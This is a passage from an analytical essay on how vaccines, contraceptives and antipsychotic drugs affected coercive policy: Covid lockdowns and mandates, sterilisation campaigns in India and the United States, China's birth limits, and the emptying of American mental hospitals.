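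The first person outside a trial received a vaccine on 8 December 2020, less than nine months after Report 9. A vaccine came soon enough for the governments that had waited for one, but they could not have been sure it would. Researchers had been looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and still had none.

### Three ways out: Britain, New Zealand and China

*Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes a record of policies in 185 countries that more than 1,500 volunteers compiled for Oxford University. Its Stringency Index combines nine measures, such as school closures and travel controls, into a score from 0 to 100. *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a European analysis that uses the index, cautions that it does not account for enforcement or compliance.

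Britain's restrictions were strictest in February 2021, after vaccination had begun, when the index reached 86.11 in all four nations of the United Kingdom. By March, governments were easing the rules and telling people that vaccination would let governments rely less on restrictions. Later in 2021 and into 2022, Britain had lighter restrictions and fewer deaths than most groups of comparable countries, but many more cases. Hale thinks the rapid vaccine rollout probably explains this. The combination of many cases and few deaths supports that view, since one would expect it from a vaccine that prevents death better than infection.

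The winter lockdown may still have been stricter than necessary. Hale cites an estimate that restrictions slowed cases and deaths most effectively at an index of 61 to 70, with diminishing returns above that. He also notes that Britain tended to act after cases had risen, a pattern associated with more deaths and longer restrictions.

Lockdowns ended partly for reasons other than vaccines. During the first year of the pandemic, governments that were not trying to eliminate the virus let cases climb higher before each new stay-at-home order. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa spent fewer days under most kinds of restriction than countries elsewhere, though vaccines reached them last. Some lockdowns would evidently have ended without a vaccine, but with more deaths.

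New Zealand waited for its vaccine under better conditions. It closed its border in March 2020 and stopped local transmission within a few months. For most of the next year its residents could go to school, work and concerts as usual, so waiting was relatively easy for them, though it was hard on citizens stuck abroad and on the tourism industry. This ended in August 2021 with an outbreak of the Delta variant, and Auckland spent more than three months under tight restrictions while health services vaccinated people. In December, with nearly 90% of people aged twelve and over fully vaccinated, the government replaced lockdowns with vaccine passes. It reopened the border in stages by July 2022.

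About fifty New Zealanders had died of Covid-19 by the end of 2021. The Omicron variant then spread widely and killed more than 2,000 in 2022. But most people were exposed to the virus only after they had been vaccinated, and total deaths from 2020 to 2022 stayed close to the number expected without a pandemic.

China also kept the virus out at first. Its officials called their policy "dynamic clearance", meaning that they would stamp out each outbreak as it appeared. In the second half of 2021 several Delta outbreaks spread to more than ten provinces each, and according to Hale and colleagues, China contained every one with fewer than 5,000 cases and no recorded deaths. (China's index score can exaggerate how many people were under lockdown, because, as Our World in Data explains, a country's score reflects its strictest region.)

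Omicron spread too easily for China to keep suppressing it without unacceptable harm. Shanghai was under lockdown for about two months in spring 2022, and protests broke out in several cities that November. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions with almost no preparation. Around 90% of people had received two vaccine doses, but only about 40% of those over eighty had received a booster. Officials reported nearly 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Many outside estimates of deaths in the whole wave are between one and two million.

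By 2022 China had little reason to delay reopening except to protect its old people better, and the government used the time badly, putting enormous effort into mass testing while vaccination of the elderly lagged. The danger was clear from Hong Kong, where Omicron killed thousands of people that spring, most of them old and many unvaccinated. China's policy saved many lives in 2020 and 2021, but in its last year it mainly postponed deaths that a vaccination campaign could have prevented.

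### How many deaths vaccines prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, made the best-known estimate. It covers 185 countries and territories, without China, and took three steps:

1. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each country, and inferred how fast the virus would have spread at each point if nobody had been immune. This rate reflects restrictions and people's behaviour.
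2. They removed the vaccines from the model, kept that rate the same, and simulated the year from 8 December 2020.
3. They subtracted the deaths in the version with vaccines from the deaths in the version without them.

One study used officially reported Covid-19 deaths to estimate that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths. Because many countries undercount deaths, it also made an estimate using *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what would be expected without a pandemic. By that measure, vaccines prevented an estimated 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would have occurred without them.

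Keeping the rate of spread the same means that, in the simulation without vaccines, governments reopen on the same dates and nobody becomes more careful, even though millions more people die. Watson and colleagues made this assumption because they could not predict how people would have reacted. Their figure is therefore best read as the number of deaths that would have followed if countries had reopened without vaccines. In a more realistic world without vaccines, fewer people would have died and many more would have spent 2021 under lockdown. Some of the benefit of vaccination was freedom from lockdown, which a count of deaths leaves out. The published margins of error, which are well under a million for the higher figure, do not cover the uncertainty about how people would have reacted.

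In 2025, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines had likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, far fewer than Watson and colleagues had estimated. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* gives a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. HealthDay (2025) reports that the 2.5 million estimate amounts to one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, and that about 90% of the people saved were sixty or older. Watson and colleagues' figure works out at one for every 280 doses.

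The lower estimate covers more years than the higher one, which makes the gap in total lives saved harder to explain. The longer period does help to explain the gap in lives saved per dose, because many later doses went to people who already had some immunity. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, on the lower estimate, 82% of the lives saved came from vaccinating people before they caught the virus.

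Protection of unvaccinated people explains only a small part of the difference. Watson and colleagues attributed 79% of the deaths prevented, or 15.5 million, to the direct protection of vaccinated people. That figure alone is about six times the lower estimate.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in several assumptions that are multiplied together. The number of deaths prevented depends on how many people would have caught the virus, what share of them would have died, and how well the vaccine protected them. If one team assumes twice as many infections as another, twice the risk of death and 1.5 times the protection, its estimate will be six times as large. Ioannidis has long argued that Covid-19 killed a smaller share of infected people than most researchers believed.

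Protection is also hard to measure, and it changed as the virus evolved. *National Near Real-Time Vaccine Effectiveness Against COVID-19 Severe Outcomes* covers Canadians aged fifty and over. A full course of vaccine reduced intensive care admissions and deaths by more than 85% under Delta. Under early Omicron, the reduction was 72% to 84%, even with a booster. *COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Against Mortality in the Omicron Period* describes a measurement problem called *healthy vaccinee bias*. People who choose vaccination tend to be healthier to begin with, so a simple comparison with unvaccinated people can overstate the vaccine's effect.

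Other estimates do not resolve the disagreement, but if they are roughly right, they suggest that 2.5 million deaths prevented worldwide over four years is too low. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports an analysis of deaths from all causes in 141 countries. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just twelve countries before mid-November 2021. The estimate of 19.8 million is probably too high, because without vaccines, people and governments would have reacted to so many deaths. Even 1.4 million deaths prevented, the bottom of the lower range, would be a very large benefit.

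### Passes and mandates

As governments lifted general restrictions, many introduced new ones for unvaccinated people. Israel began its "Green Pass" in early 2021. Hale and colleagues found that by August 2022, about 140 countries had at some point set different rules for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and 75 had made vaccination compulsory for at least some groups. Many mandates applied to particular jobs, such as health care or teaching. Indonesia, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan required vaccination of all adults.

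In countries with different rules for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the gap was usually small, averaging about 7 points on the Stringency Index in 2022. In France it reached almost 52 points, because people needed a pass for long-distance trains, cinemas, bars and some shops. Austria ordered unvaccinated people to stay at home in November 2021. It then passed a law requiring nearly all adults to be vaccinated, but suspended the law before enforcing it and later repealed it.

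The case for compulsory vaccination was weaker than it had been for smallpox. Smallpox vaccination protected neighbours as well as the person vaccinated. Covid-19 vaccines also reduced transmission, but less so as the virus evolved, and most of their benefit went to the people who took them. Supporters of compulsion could still argue that unvaccinated patients were filling hospitals that everyone needed. That argument was strong in the winter of 2021, but weakened as more people gained immunity and Omicron proved milder.

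Covid passes probably raised vaccination rates in some countries. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues projected how uptake in three countries would have continued without them. They estimated in 2022 that passes had raised the vaccinated share of the population by about 13 percentage points in France, 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany by the end of 2021. These estimates depend on that projection, but the French increase is large enough that a fair amount of error would not eliminate it.

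American evidence is less favourable to mandates. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards compared states that imposed vaccine mandates with states that banned them, and reported in 2024 that mandates had made no clear difference to Covid-19 vaccination. People in the mandate states were later less likely to take boosters and flu vaccines than the comparison would predict. The French pass may have worked better because it affected almost everyone's daily life, while American state mandates mostly covered certain jobs. The later reluctance resembles the resentment that Greenough thought coercion had left in South Asia.

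Trust in medicine fell in the United States. In surveys by Roy Perlis and colleagues, the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals dropped from about 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024. Measles vaccination among children starting school fell from about 95% before the pandemic to 92.5% in the 2024–25 school year. Mandates may have contributed, but so may missed appointments, easier exemptions and political campaigns against vaccines. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these causes.

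Worldwide figures give less reason to blame compulsion. The share of infants who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, then recovered to 85% in 2024. Disruption to clinics explains this pattern better than a lasting loss of trust would, though the average could hide such a loss in particular countries.

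## Contraception and coercive population control

Long-lasting contraceptives, which spread in the 1960s, gave some governments a new way to control people, whereas Covid-19 vaccines later gave governments a reason to lift restrictions. Weinberg had hoped that the intra-uterine device (IUD) would spare India the slow work of changing how many children people wanted. Ten years later, Indian officials were pushing millions of people into surgical sterilisation.

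### The fear of overpopulation

In the late 1960s the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. This was mainly because vaccines, antibiotics and malaria control had cut deaths, especially among children, while birth rates in poor countries stayed high. India's 1961 census showed that the population had grown 21% in ten years, and many experts expected famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

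Some writers concluded that voluntary birth control would work too slowly. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable licences to have children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have offered helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments for a plan to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children. He defended the idea as "coercion in a good cause", as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*.

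President Johnson put pressure on India by insisting that American food aid be tied to population control, according to *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* (Sreenivas, 2021). Time's *India: The Loop Way* reported in 1965 that the country needed 600,000 tons of American wheat a month to avoid food riots. Indian officials did not need much persuading, though. India had been the first country to adopt a national family planning policy, in the early 1950s, and foreign money never exceeded a tenth of its health budget.

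### What happened to the IUD in India

In 1965, India began large-scale insertion of a plastic loop designed by the American doctor Jack Lippes. A doctor placed it in the womb, where it could prevent pregnancy for years. An official committee thought mass use could help cut the birth rate from 41 to 25 per thousand people by 1977, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Mukerji Committee Report*. The Press' *Contraceptive for Indian Women* (1965) reported a plan for two million loops in 1966–67 and five million a year after that. A year later, Lippes recommended ten million a year from 1968 (The Press' *Birth-Rate in India*, 1966).

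Weinberg shared this confidence, and in December 1966 he cited India's early experience with the device as support. Insertions peaked that year. The figures below come from Karin (1971), in *Present Status and Future Plans on the Use of Contraceptives in India*.

| Year from April | IUD insertions | Share of IUD target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 910,000 | 22% | 887,000 |
| 1967–68 | 669,000 | 16% | 1,840,000 |
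| 1968–69 | 479,000 | 23% | 1,665,000 |
| 1969–70 | 459,000 | 57% | 1,422,000 |
| 1970–71 (provisional) | 458,000 | 45% | 1,276,000 |

The share of the target that was met rose after 1967–68 only because officials had cut the target, from about four million insertions to 2.1 million in 1968–69 and 800,000 in 1969–70. Weinberg's forecast was wrong for India, where doctors had inserted 3.8 million loops by March 1971 but only about 1.5 million couples, or 1.6% of those of reproductive age, still had protection from one. *India's Population Policy* (Gulhati 1977) gives almost the same share for 1976, and in India's national health survey of 2019–21 only about 2% of married women were using an IUD.

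Sreenivas attributes much of the failure to haste. The first loops arrived unsterilised, with one inserter for every twenty. Poorly trained staff fitted them in crowded temporary camps, and many women had no follow-up. From October 1966 the central government paid states eleven rupees per insertion, to be divided among patients, staff and the "motivators" who recruited the patients. This gave many people a reason to bring women in, but few a reason to look after them later. Some staff refused to remove a loop when a woman asked.

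Officials blamed rumours for the fall in demand. Some rumours were false, such as the claim that loops caused cancer, but the side effects were real. Indian doctors who followed 3,188 women with IUDs recorded heavy bleeding in 570 of them. Takeshita's *Biopolitique du stérilet* (2015) describes how women removed the loops themselves and warned friends and relatives.

Weinberg had considered only the mother's decisions, but a safe insertion also depended on someone screening her for infection, sterilising the device, explaining the side effects and seeing her again if she bled. A good maternal health service could have done this. But in 1966 the Indian government, on United Nations advice, relieved its family planning directorate of responsibility for maternal and child health so that field workers could concentrate on birth control.

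The IUD did better in Taiwan and South Korea, which also ran mass campaigns in the 1960s. Their birth rates fell quickly, though both countries were becoming richer and better educated. Current IUDs are more than 99% effective, and Takeshita put the number of users worldwide at 150 million in 2015.

The IUD attracted Weinberg because women had to agree to contraception fewer times, but this also gave them fewer chances to refuse, which made the device easy to abuse. A woman can stop taking a pill whenever she likes, but she usually needs a doctor to remove an IUD. Some of the device's promoters valued it for this reason. Alan Guttmacher, a leading American advocate of birth control, said that "once the damn thing is in, the patient cannot change her mind". At a conference in New York in 1962, another doctor suggested that the individual patient might be "expendable".

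### Sterilisation during the Emergency

As the loop lost favour, India relied more on sterilisation, which also takes a single decision but is usually permanent. Vasectomy, the operation for men, is quick and needs only a local anaesthetic. From 1970 officials held mass vasectomy camps with a festival atmosphere. At one camp in Kerala in July 1971, doctors performed more than 63,000 operations. Camps paid each man between 70 and 150 rupees, while most of the men who came earned less than 100 rupees a month. Attendance tended to rise when harvests failed, which suggests many men came because they needed the money.

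In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, whom a court had just found guilty of electoral malpractice, declared a state of emergency. She jailed opponents, censored the press and suspended the right to challenge detention in court. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took charge of population control. A new policy in April 1976 raised the payments for sterilisation and allowed states to make it compulsory.

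No compulsory sterilisation law ever took effect. Maharashtra's legislature passed one for couples with three or more children, but the central government had not approved it when the Emergency ended. Officials found that they could do without it. Gulhati points out that the Indian state was a citizen's employer, landlord and creditor, and issued the licences and ration cards on which people depended. In practice the pressure worked in stages:

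1. The central government set a target for each state, and states divided theirs among districts and then among individual employees.
2. Teachers, clerks and other employees could lose their pay or promotion unless they underwent sterilisation or produced certificates showing that they had persuaded others to do so.
3. Employees passed the pressure on. One Delhi teacher threatened to fail pupils whose parents did not hand over a certificate, and housing officials demanded certificates from people whose homes the government had demolished.
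4. Middlemen bought and sold certificates, so people with money could avoid the operation and people without it could not.

In some places the police used violence. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) puts the total at 8.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77, of which 6.2 million were vasectomies. The official target was 4.3 million, according to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University. Surgeons performed 1.7 million operations in September 1976, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

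The campaign may have achieved very little even by its own aim of reducing fertility. Singh and Vincent compared districts where sterilisation had risen most steeply with the rest, before and after 1976, and found no evidence that the campaign had reduced fertility. Their method would miss an effect that was equal in every district. But a likely reason for the result is that officials with quotas to fill took whoever was easiest to get. Gulhati cites a late-1960s survey in which 62% of vasectomised men had a wife aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. Many of these couples would have had few or no more children anyway.

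In the same comparison, murders rose by 17% and reported rapes by 33% in the districts with the most coercion, relative to the others, and the gap lasted for decades. Singh and Vincent found no clear difference in trends before 1976, which supports their claim that the campaign was responsible. However, coercion was not assigned to districts at random, and the rise in reported rapes may partly reflect more willingness to report them.

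Voters ended the campaign at the election Mrs Gandhi called for March 1977. Her Congress party lost power nationally for the first time since independence. She lost her own seat, and her party did worst in the states where she and Sanjay had pushed population control hardest. The new government rejected compulsion, and sterilisations fell below one million the following year. Voters were also angry about mass arrests and slum clearance, so it is hard to say how many votes Congress lost because of sterilisation. Sreenivas warns against reading the result as a rejection of population control itself, since Mrs Gandhi returned to office in 1980 and received a United Nations population award in 1983.

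After 1977 politicians avoided vasectomy, and the programme turned to women, who soon accounted for more than 80% of sterilisations. Targets and payments continued. India formally dropped national targets in 1996, but rights groups still warned years later, in *India: Target-Driven Sterilization Harming Women*, that state and central targets put pressure on women. In 2014 thirteen women died after operations at camps in Chhattisgarh. Two years later the Supreme Court ordered the government to end such camps within three years. Political and legal action, rather than better contraceptives, reduced the coercion. An election had stopped the worst of it, and almost forty years later a court dealt with part of what remained.

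### The Green Revolution

Meanwhile, another technology, high-yielding wheat and rice, was weakening the case for compulsion. The spread of these crops, beginning in the 1960s, is called the *Green Revolution*. Traditional wheat grows tall and falls over if fertiliser makes its head too heavy. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico developed short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry much more grain. India tried the seeds in 1963 and imported them in bulk during the food crisis of 1965 to 1967.

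Sreenivas reports that India's wheat harvest grew by 150% within five years. Part of that growth was recovery from drought, but the crop still roughly doubled between the good harvest of 1964–65 and that of 1970–71, from about 12 to 24 million tonnes. Food imports fell, which reduced the power of a foreign government to attach conditions to wheat.

The seeds account for much of this, but not all. They needed fertiliser and reliable water, and Indian farmers invested in both partly because the government had begun to guarantee them a price. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that, without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had 13% to 14% fewer calories in 2000. There would have been more hunger, but probably not the mass starvation that Ehrlich predicted, because farmers would have responded to higher prices by cultivating more land.

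Gollin and two other economists estimated in 2021 that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because higher yields raised incomes and people with higher incomes had fewer children. Their finding contradicts Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that more food leads to more people. If the estimate is roughly right, better seeds slowed population growth more than the Emergency did.

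The Green Revolution increased the food supply and so removed the best argument for compulsory population control, but officials continued to use it. India's harshest population campaign coincided with some of its largest harvest gains. By then the programme had its own department, targets and foreign supporters, and officials had come to see population control as a cure for poverty in general.

### Eugenic sterilisation in the United States

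Vasectomy was part of a coercive programme long before the Emergency. Surgeons began using it in the 1890s, and a prison doctor in Indiana soon tried it on inmates. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. Supporters of these laws believed in *eugenics*, the idea of improving the population by controlling who has children. Earlier proposals had relied on castration, which most legislators found too cruel, and vasectomy made the laws acceptable because it was milder.

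In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. The state had labelled Carrie Buck "feeble-minded", though she had made the honour roll at school, and a relative of her foster family had probably raped her. Doctors later sterilised her sister too. Astral Codex Ten puts the number of people sterilised nationwide at 60,000 to 150,000. The lower figure is the usual count of operations under the state laws.

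Court rulings did little to end compulsory sterilisation. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising repeat criminals, because it applied to thieves but not to embezzlers. The Court has never overruled *Buck*. The number of operations fell in most states during the 1940s, when many surgeons went to war, and did not return to its old level. By then geneticists had discredited the science, and Nazi Germany had shown where such laws could lead. The contraceptive pill arrived in 1960, too late to explain the decline.

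Some states continued to sterilise people regardless. North Carolina carried out most of its sterilisations after 1945 and kept its eugenics board until the 1970s. In 1973 a clinic in Alabama had two sisters aged about twelve and fourteen, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, sterilised. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a form with an X, believing it authorised contraceptive injections. The girls had been receiving such injections, and the clinic turned to surgery when it could no longer supply them. Their lawsuit led to federal rules on consent. In this case, staff who had decided that certain people should not have children moved easily from a newer contraceptive to sterilisation, which was older and permanent.

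### China before and after the one-child policy

China introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and enforced it with heavy fines, loss of jobs and, in many places, forced abortion. Contraceptive technology was central to the policy. Takeshita explains that local rules often required women to have an IUD fitted after their first birth. The government used steel rings without the usual string so that women could not easily remove them. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed about 20 million sterilisations.

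Most of the fall in Chinese fertility happened before the one-child policy. The total fertility rate, roughly the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, fell from 5.7 in 1969 to 2.7 in 1978 (Chen and Huang, *The power of the government*). Ten years later it was still 2.5 (Batson 2018, *Chinese population controls before the one-child policy*).

The earlier fall was only partly voluntary. During the 1970s the government pressed couples to marry later, wait about four years between births and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Women who exceeded the limit faced strong pressure to have an abortion. Chen and Huang consider the agencies that ran this campaign important to the decline. China therefore did not need a one-child limit for fertility to fall rapidly before 1979, but persuasion alone might not have been enough. Thailand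 provides better evidence that persuasion can be enough. It relied mainly on a voluntary programme, and its fertility fell from about 5.6 births per woman in 1970 to 2.1 in 1990.

Researchers still disagree about how much the one-child policy lowered fertility. SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a Stanford University research brief, reports Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi's estimate that the policy caused 38% of China's fertility decline, with education, urban life and the cost of raising children probably causing the rest. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) reject both the claim that the policy caused a dramatic fall and the official claim that it prevented 400 million births. The 400 million figure assumes that fertility would have stayed high without the policy, which is hard to believe because fertility fell across most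 of East Asia.

The government replaced the policy with a two-child limit in 2016 and a three-child limit in 2021 because the workforce was shrinking and the population was ageing. No court forced the change, and officials did not say that contraception had made the policy unnecessary. The government had kept the policy for decades after fertility fell below the level needed to replace the population, partly because a large bureaucracy depended on it.

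### What lowers fertility

The best-known experiment on family planning took place in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. In 1975 researchers had workers hand out contraceptive pills door to door. Use rose quickly, then fell as many women stopped because of side effects. In October 1977 the researchers began a more ambitious programme in about 70 villages. Trained local women visited every married woman at home every two weeks, offered a choice of methods and helped with side effects. About 70 neighbouring villages received only the usual government services. Staff recorded births and deaths in both areas.

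Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz later found that by 1982 fertility was about 15% lower in the programme villages than in the others, and that the gap lasted until 1996. Villages had not been assigned at random, but the two areas had similar fertility beforehand, so the programme probably caused most of the gap. This shows that a voluntary service can reduce births where women are poor and few have been to school. The service mattered a great deal, since the pills alone had achieved little.

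Fertility in Bangladesh as a whole roughly halved over the same twenty years, however, so a 15% gap is only a small part of the story. (It may understate what family planning can do, because the government was expanding its own home visits in the comparison villages.)

In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett argued that contraception explains little of the difference in fertility between countries. He divided fertility into two parts:

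actual fertility = wanted births + unwanted births

Using surveys that asked women how many children they wanted, Pritchett found that wanted births accounted for about 90% of the variation in fertility between countries. Women in high-fertility countries mostly had many children because they wanted many. Countries where more women used contraception did not have clearly fewer unwanted births. Pritchett accepted the Matlab result but thought the programme too expensive to copy, since he estimated that each birth prevented cost more than Bangladesh's annual income per head.

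The demographer John Bongaarts replied that this understates the effect of contraception. Suppose women in one country want six children and have seven, while women in another want two and have three. Each country has one unwanted birth per woman, so wanted births account for the whole difference between them. But a woman who wants two children must avoid pregnancy for many more of her fertile years, and without contraception she might also have six or seven. Contraception can therefore prevent far more births in the second country even though the number of unwanted births is the same.

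Bongaarts also stressed that millions of women who wanted no more children were not using contraception. Other critics added that family planning campaigns may change how many children people want, which would make the number of wanted births partly a result of the programme. Pritchett could answer that people who want small families usually manage to limit births. French couples began having fewer children in the eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives.

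A recent trial supports Pritchett's view, at least for places where people want large families. In a study of more than 14,000 households in rural Burkina Faso, Pascaline Dupas and colleagues offered randomly chosen women free contraception for three years, and births did not fall. The results from Matlab and Burkina Faso are compatible if contraception mainly helps people have the number of children they already want. In Matlab, many women wanted to stop having children or delay the next one, and needed help to do it.

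India fits this explanation fairly well. Gulhati reports that over half of parents surveyed in the 1950s wanted at least four children, which was sensible when many children died young. In 1970, 56% of couples in which the wife had been to college used birth control, compared with 10% of those in which she could not read. He also cites an estimate that social and economic conditions explained about half of the differences between Indian states in family planning results, and that programme effort explained the other half. Indian fertility has since fallen to about two children per woman, without another Emergency. Technology helped, since many Indian women rely on sterilisation, but women also had more schooling and could expect their children to survive.

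None of these researchers' findings gives much support to compulsion. Where people want small families, a government needs only to offer decent contraceptive services. It can prevent births that people want only by overriding their wishes, and India's experience shows the harm this does.

### Governments that want more births

By 2026 many governments were worried about too few births. China recorded about 18 million births in 2016, the first year of the two-child limit, and about 7.9 million in 2025. Lifting the limits did not bring large families back, which is what one would expect if fertility depends mostly on how many children people want. The government now pays parents an annual subsidy for each child under three. In January 2026 it began charging 13% value-added tax on condoms and other contraceptives, which had been exempt since 1993. The tax is trivial compared with the cost of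 raising a child, so it will probably have little effect on births.

Iran has gone further, with a 2021 law that ended free contraception in public clinics and restricted sterilisation, with exceptions for women's health. A voluntary programme there had earlier helped to bring fertility down from more than six children per woman in the mid-1980s to about two by 2000, one of the fastest falls on record.

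Romania tried harsher methods in 1966, the year of Weinberg's essay. Its government banned most abortions and made contraceptives very hard to get. Fertility jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman within a year, then gradually fell to about two by the early 1980s as people found ways around the ban. Thousands of women died from illegal abortions.

Contraception can serve any of these policies, and it can also help people escape them. Takeshita describes women who used the IUD, partly because it is inconspicuous, to avoid pregnancy against their husbands' wishes. After 2016 the Chinese government offered free IUD removal to women it now allowed to have another child. Many were angry because officials had required them to have an IUD.

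## Antipsychotic drugs and the closing of mental hospitals

Indian and Chinese officials used contraceptives to compel people, whereas many people credit antipsychotic drugs, which reduce hallucinations and delusions, with ending the long confinement of the mentally ill. In 1955 American state and county mental hospitals held about 559,000 patients, many of them against their will. *Reducing Mass Incarceration* (Harcourt, 2011) puts the number at 55,000 in 2000, a fall of just over 90%. Historians call this emptying of the hospitals *deinstitutionalisation*.

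The familiar explanation is chlorpromazine, a drug first used to sedate surgical patients. Before it, the main treatments for severe mental illness were electric shocks, insulin-induced comas and lobotomy, all of which required a hospital. In *The First Year's Experience with Large-Scale Use of Chlorpromazine and Reserpine*, Brill (1956) told Congress that chlorpromazine and a second drug, reserpine, had become generally available in spring 1954. The number of patients peaked in 1955 and then began to fall. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who campaigned for medical research, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that New York's state hospitals had gone from 93,000 patients in 1955 to 21,000, which she called "a fantastic decline, due to research entirely".

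### New York's first years with the drugs

The best evidence for this view comes from New York. Its mental hospital population had grown by about 2,000 a year for a decade, and by 2,500 in the last year before the state began large-scale drug treatment in 1955. The following year it fell by 500. Henry Brill, an assistant commissioner in the state's mental health department, and his colleague Robert Patton reported these figures in *Analysis of 1955-1956 Population Fall in New York State Mental Hospitals* (1957). They found no other important change in treatment that year, so it is reasonable to credit the drugs with most of the reversal.

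Their follow-up, *Analysis of Population Reduction in New York State Mental Hospitals*, reports that the hospitals' population fell by 4,100, or about 4%, in the first four years. The fall was greatest among people with schizophrenia, which the drugs treat best, while most other groups stayed level or grew. Over the same period, staff cut their use of restraint and seclusion to an eighth of its former level. The drugs therefore seem to have reduced compulsion inside the hospitals much faster than they reduced the number of patients.

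By 1959 New York had also converted locked wards to open ones, hired more staff and started new programmes, and Brill and Patton could no longer say how much each change had contributed. They believed in the drugs and had watched them work, but they rejected the opinion, already common in some circles, that mental hospitals would soon be empty. They thought the drugs might eventually reduce New York's patient population by about a quarter. If Lasker's figures are right, it later fell by more than three quarters.

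Many of the discharged patients also came back. *First admissions and readmissions to New York State Mental Hospitals* (Moon and Patton, 1965) listed their return as one of three main reasons admissions had grown so quickly.

### When and where the hospitals emptied

Mechanic and Rochefort (1990), in *Deinstitutionalization*, set out the national figures.

| Year | Patients at year end | Change over five years |
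|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 558,922 | |
| 1960 | 535,540 | −4.2% |
| 1965 | 475,202 | −11.3% |
| 1970 | 337,619 | −29.0% |
| 1975 | 193,436 | −42.7% |
| 1980 | 132,164 | −31.7% |
| 1985 | 109,939 | −16.8% |

More than three quarters of the fall to 1985 came between 1965 and 1980, after the drugs had been in use for a decade. But the table understates the change before 1965, because the number of patients had been growing by about 9,300 a year in the early 1950s. At that rate the hospitals would have had about 652,000 patients in 1965, 177,000 more than they did. That gap is twice the recorded fall up to 1965. Even if the drugs caused most of the gap, their main effect in those years was to stop the hospitals from growing.

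In 1985 the sociologist William Gronfein tested the drug explanation by comparing states. He found a statistical relation between the fall in a state's hospital population and its involvement in Medicaid, the health programme for poor people that began in 1966, but none between that fall and the introduction of the drugs. However, at least 37 states were using chlorpromazine or a similar drug by 1956, and a comparison between states cannot easily detect the effect of a cause that reached nearly all of them at once. Gronfein's result therefore does not settle how much the drugs did nationally, but the drugs are a poor explanation of why some states moved so much faster than others. Between 1973 and 1983 one state cut its hospital population by more than 80%, while three made no cut or took in more patients.

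Countries differed just as much, although doctors across the developed world knew of the drugs by the late 1950s. England's mental hospital population began to fall around 1954, but never as fast as America's. Ontario's rose until 1960, then dropped from about 19,500 to 5,000 by 1976. *De-institutionalisation and trans-institutionalisation* reports that Norway's psychiatric hospitals added beds after the drugs arrived, and that the average number of inpatients hardly changed until the late 1960s. Austria kept most of its hospital care, and Japan's private psychiatric hospitals were still expanding around 1980.

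### Medicaid and the nursing home

The way America paid for the care of mentally ill people changed greatly in the mid-1960s. States had paid for their own mental hospitals. Medicaid now paid at least half the cost of nursing home care for poor patients, but it did not cover most patients in institutions that mainly treated mental illness. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid's Institution for Mental Diseases (IMD) Exclusion* (2025) explains that Congress wanted states to remain responsible for psychiatric hospital care. In practice, the rule gave states a financial reason to stop providing it.

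Suppose, to use invented figures, that a patient costs $100 a week in a state hospital and $120 in a nursing home. Moving the patient raises the total cost by $20 a week, but the state's share falls from $100 to at most $60. The state therefore saves at least $40 a week, whether or not the patient is better off.

The exclusion cannot fully explain the decline, because Congress made an exception for people aged 65 and over, and many of the patients whom states moved to nursing homes were elderly. Medicaid and Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, also paid for a huge expansion of nursing homes, which probably mattered as much because it gave hospitals somewhere to send patients. Larger disability benefits and more public housing similarly helped hospitals discharge younger patients. The hospital population fell by 1.75% a year between 1955 and 1965, and by 8.6% a year over the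 next ten years.

The drugs and the money probably worked together, since few nursing homes would have taken severely disturbed patients without a way to calm them. But many of these patients had only moved from one institution to another. In the late 1980s, American nursing homes held about 1.5 million people, of whom 30% to 75% had a serious psychiatric disorder or dementia, depending on the definition. Most of the old hospitals also stayed open. The country had 286 state and county mental hospitals in 1986, eleven more than in 1955, though they were far smaller.

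### Kennedy's community centres

In February 1963 President Kennedy asked Congress to replace the state hospitals with local mental health centres, and to halve the number of patients in custody within a decade or two. Harcourt quotes him crediting the plan to "the new drugs acquired and developed in recent years", which he said would allow most patients to be treated quickly and successfully in their own communities. Congress passed the law that year.

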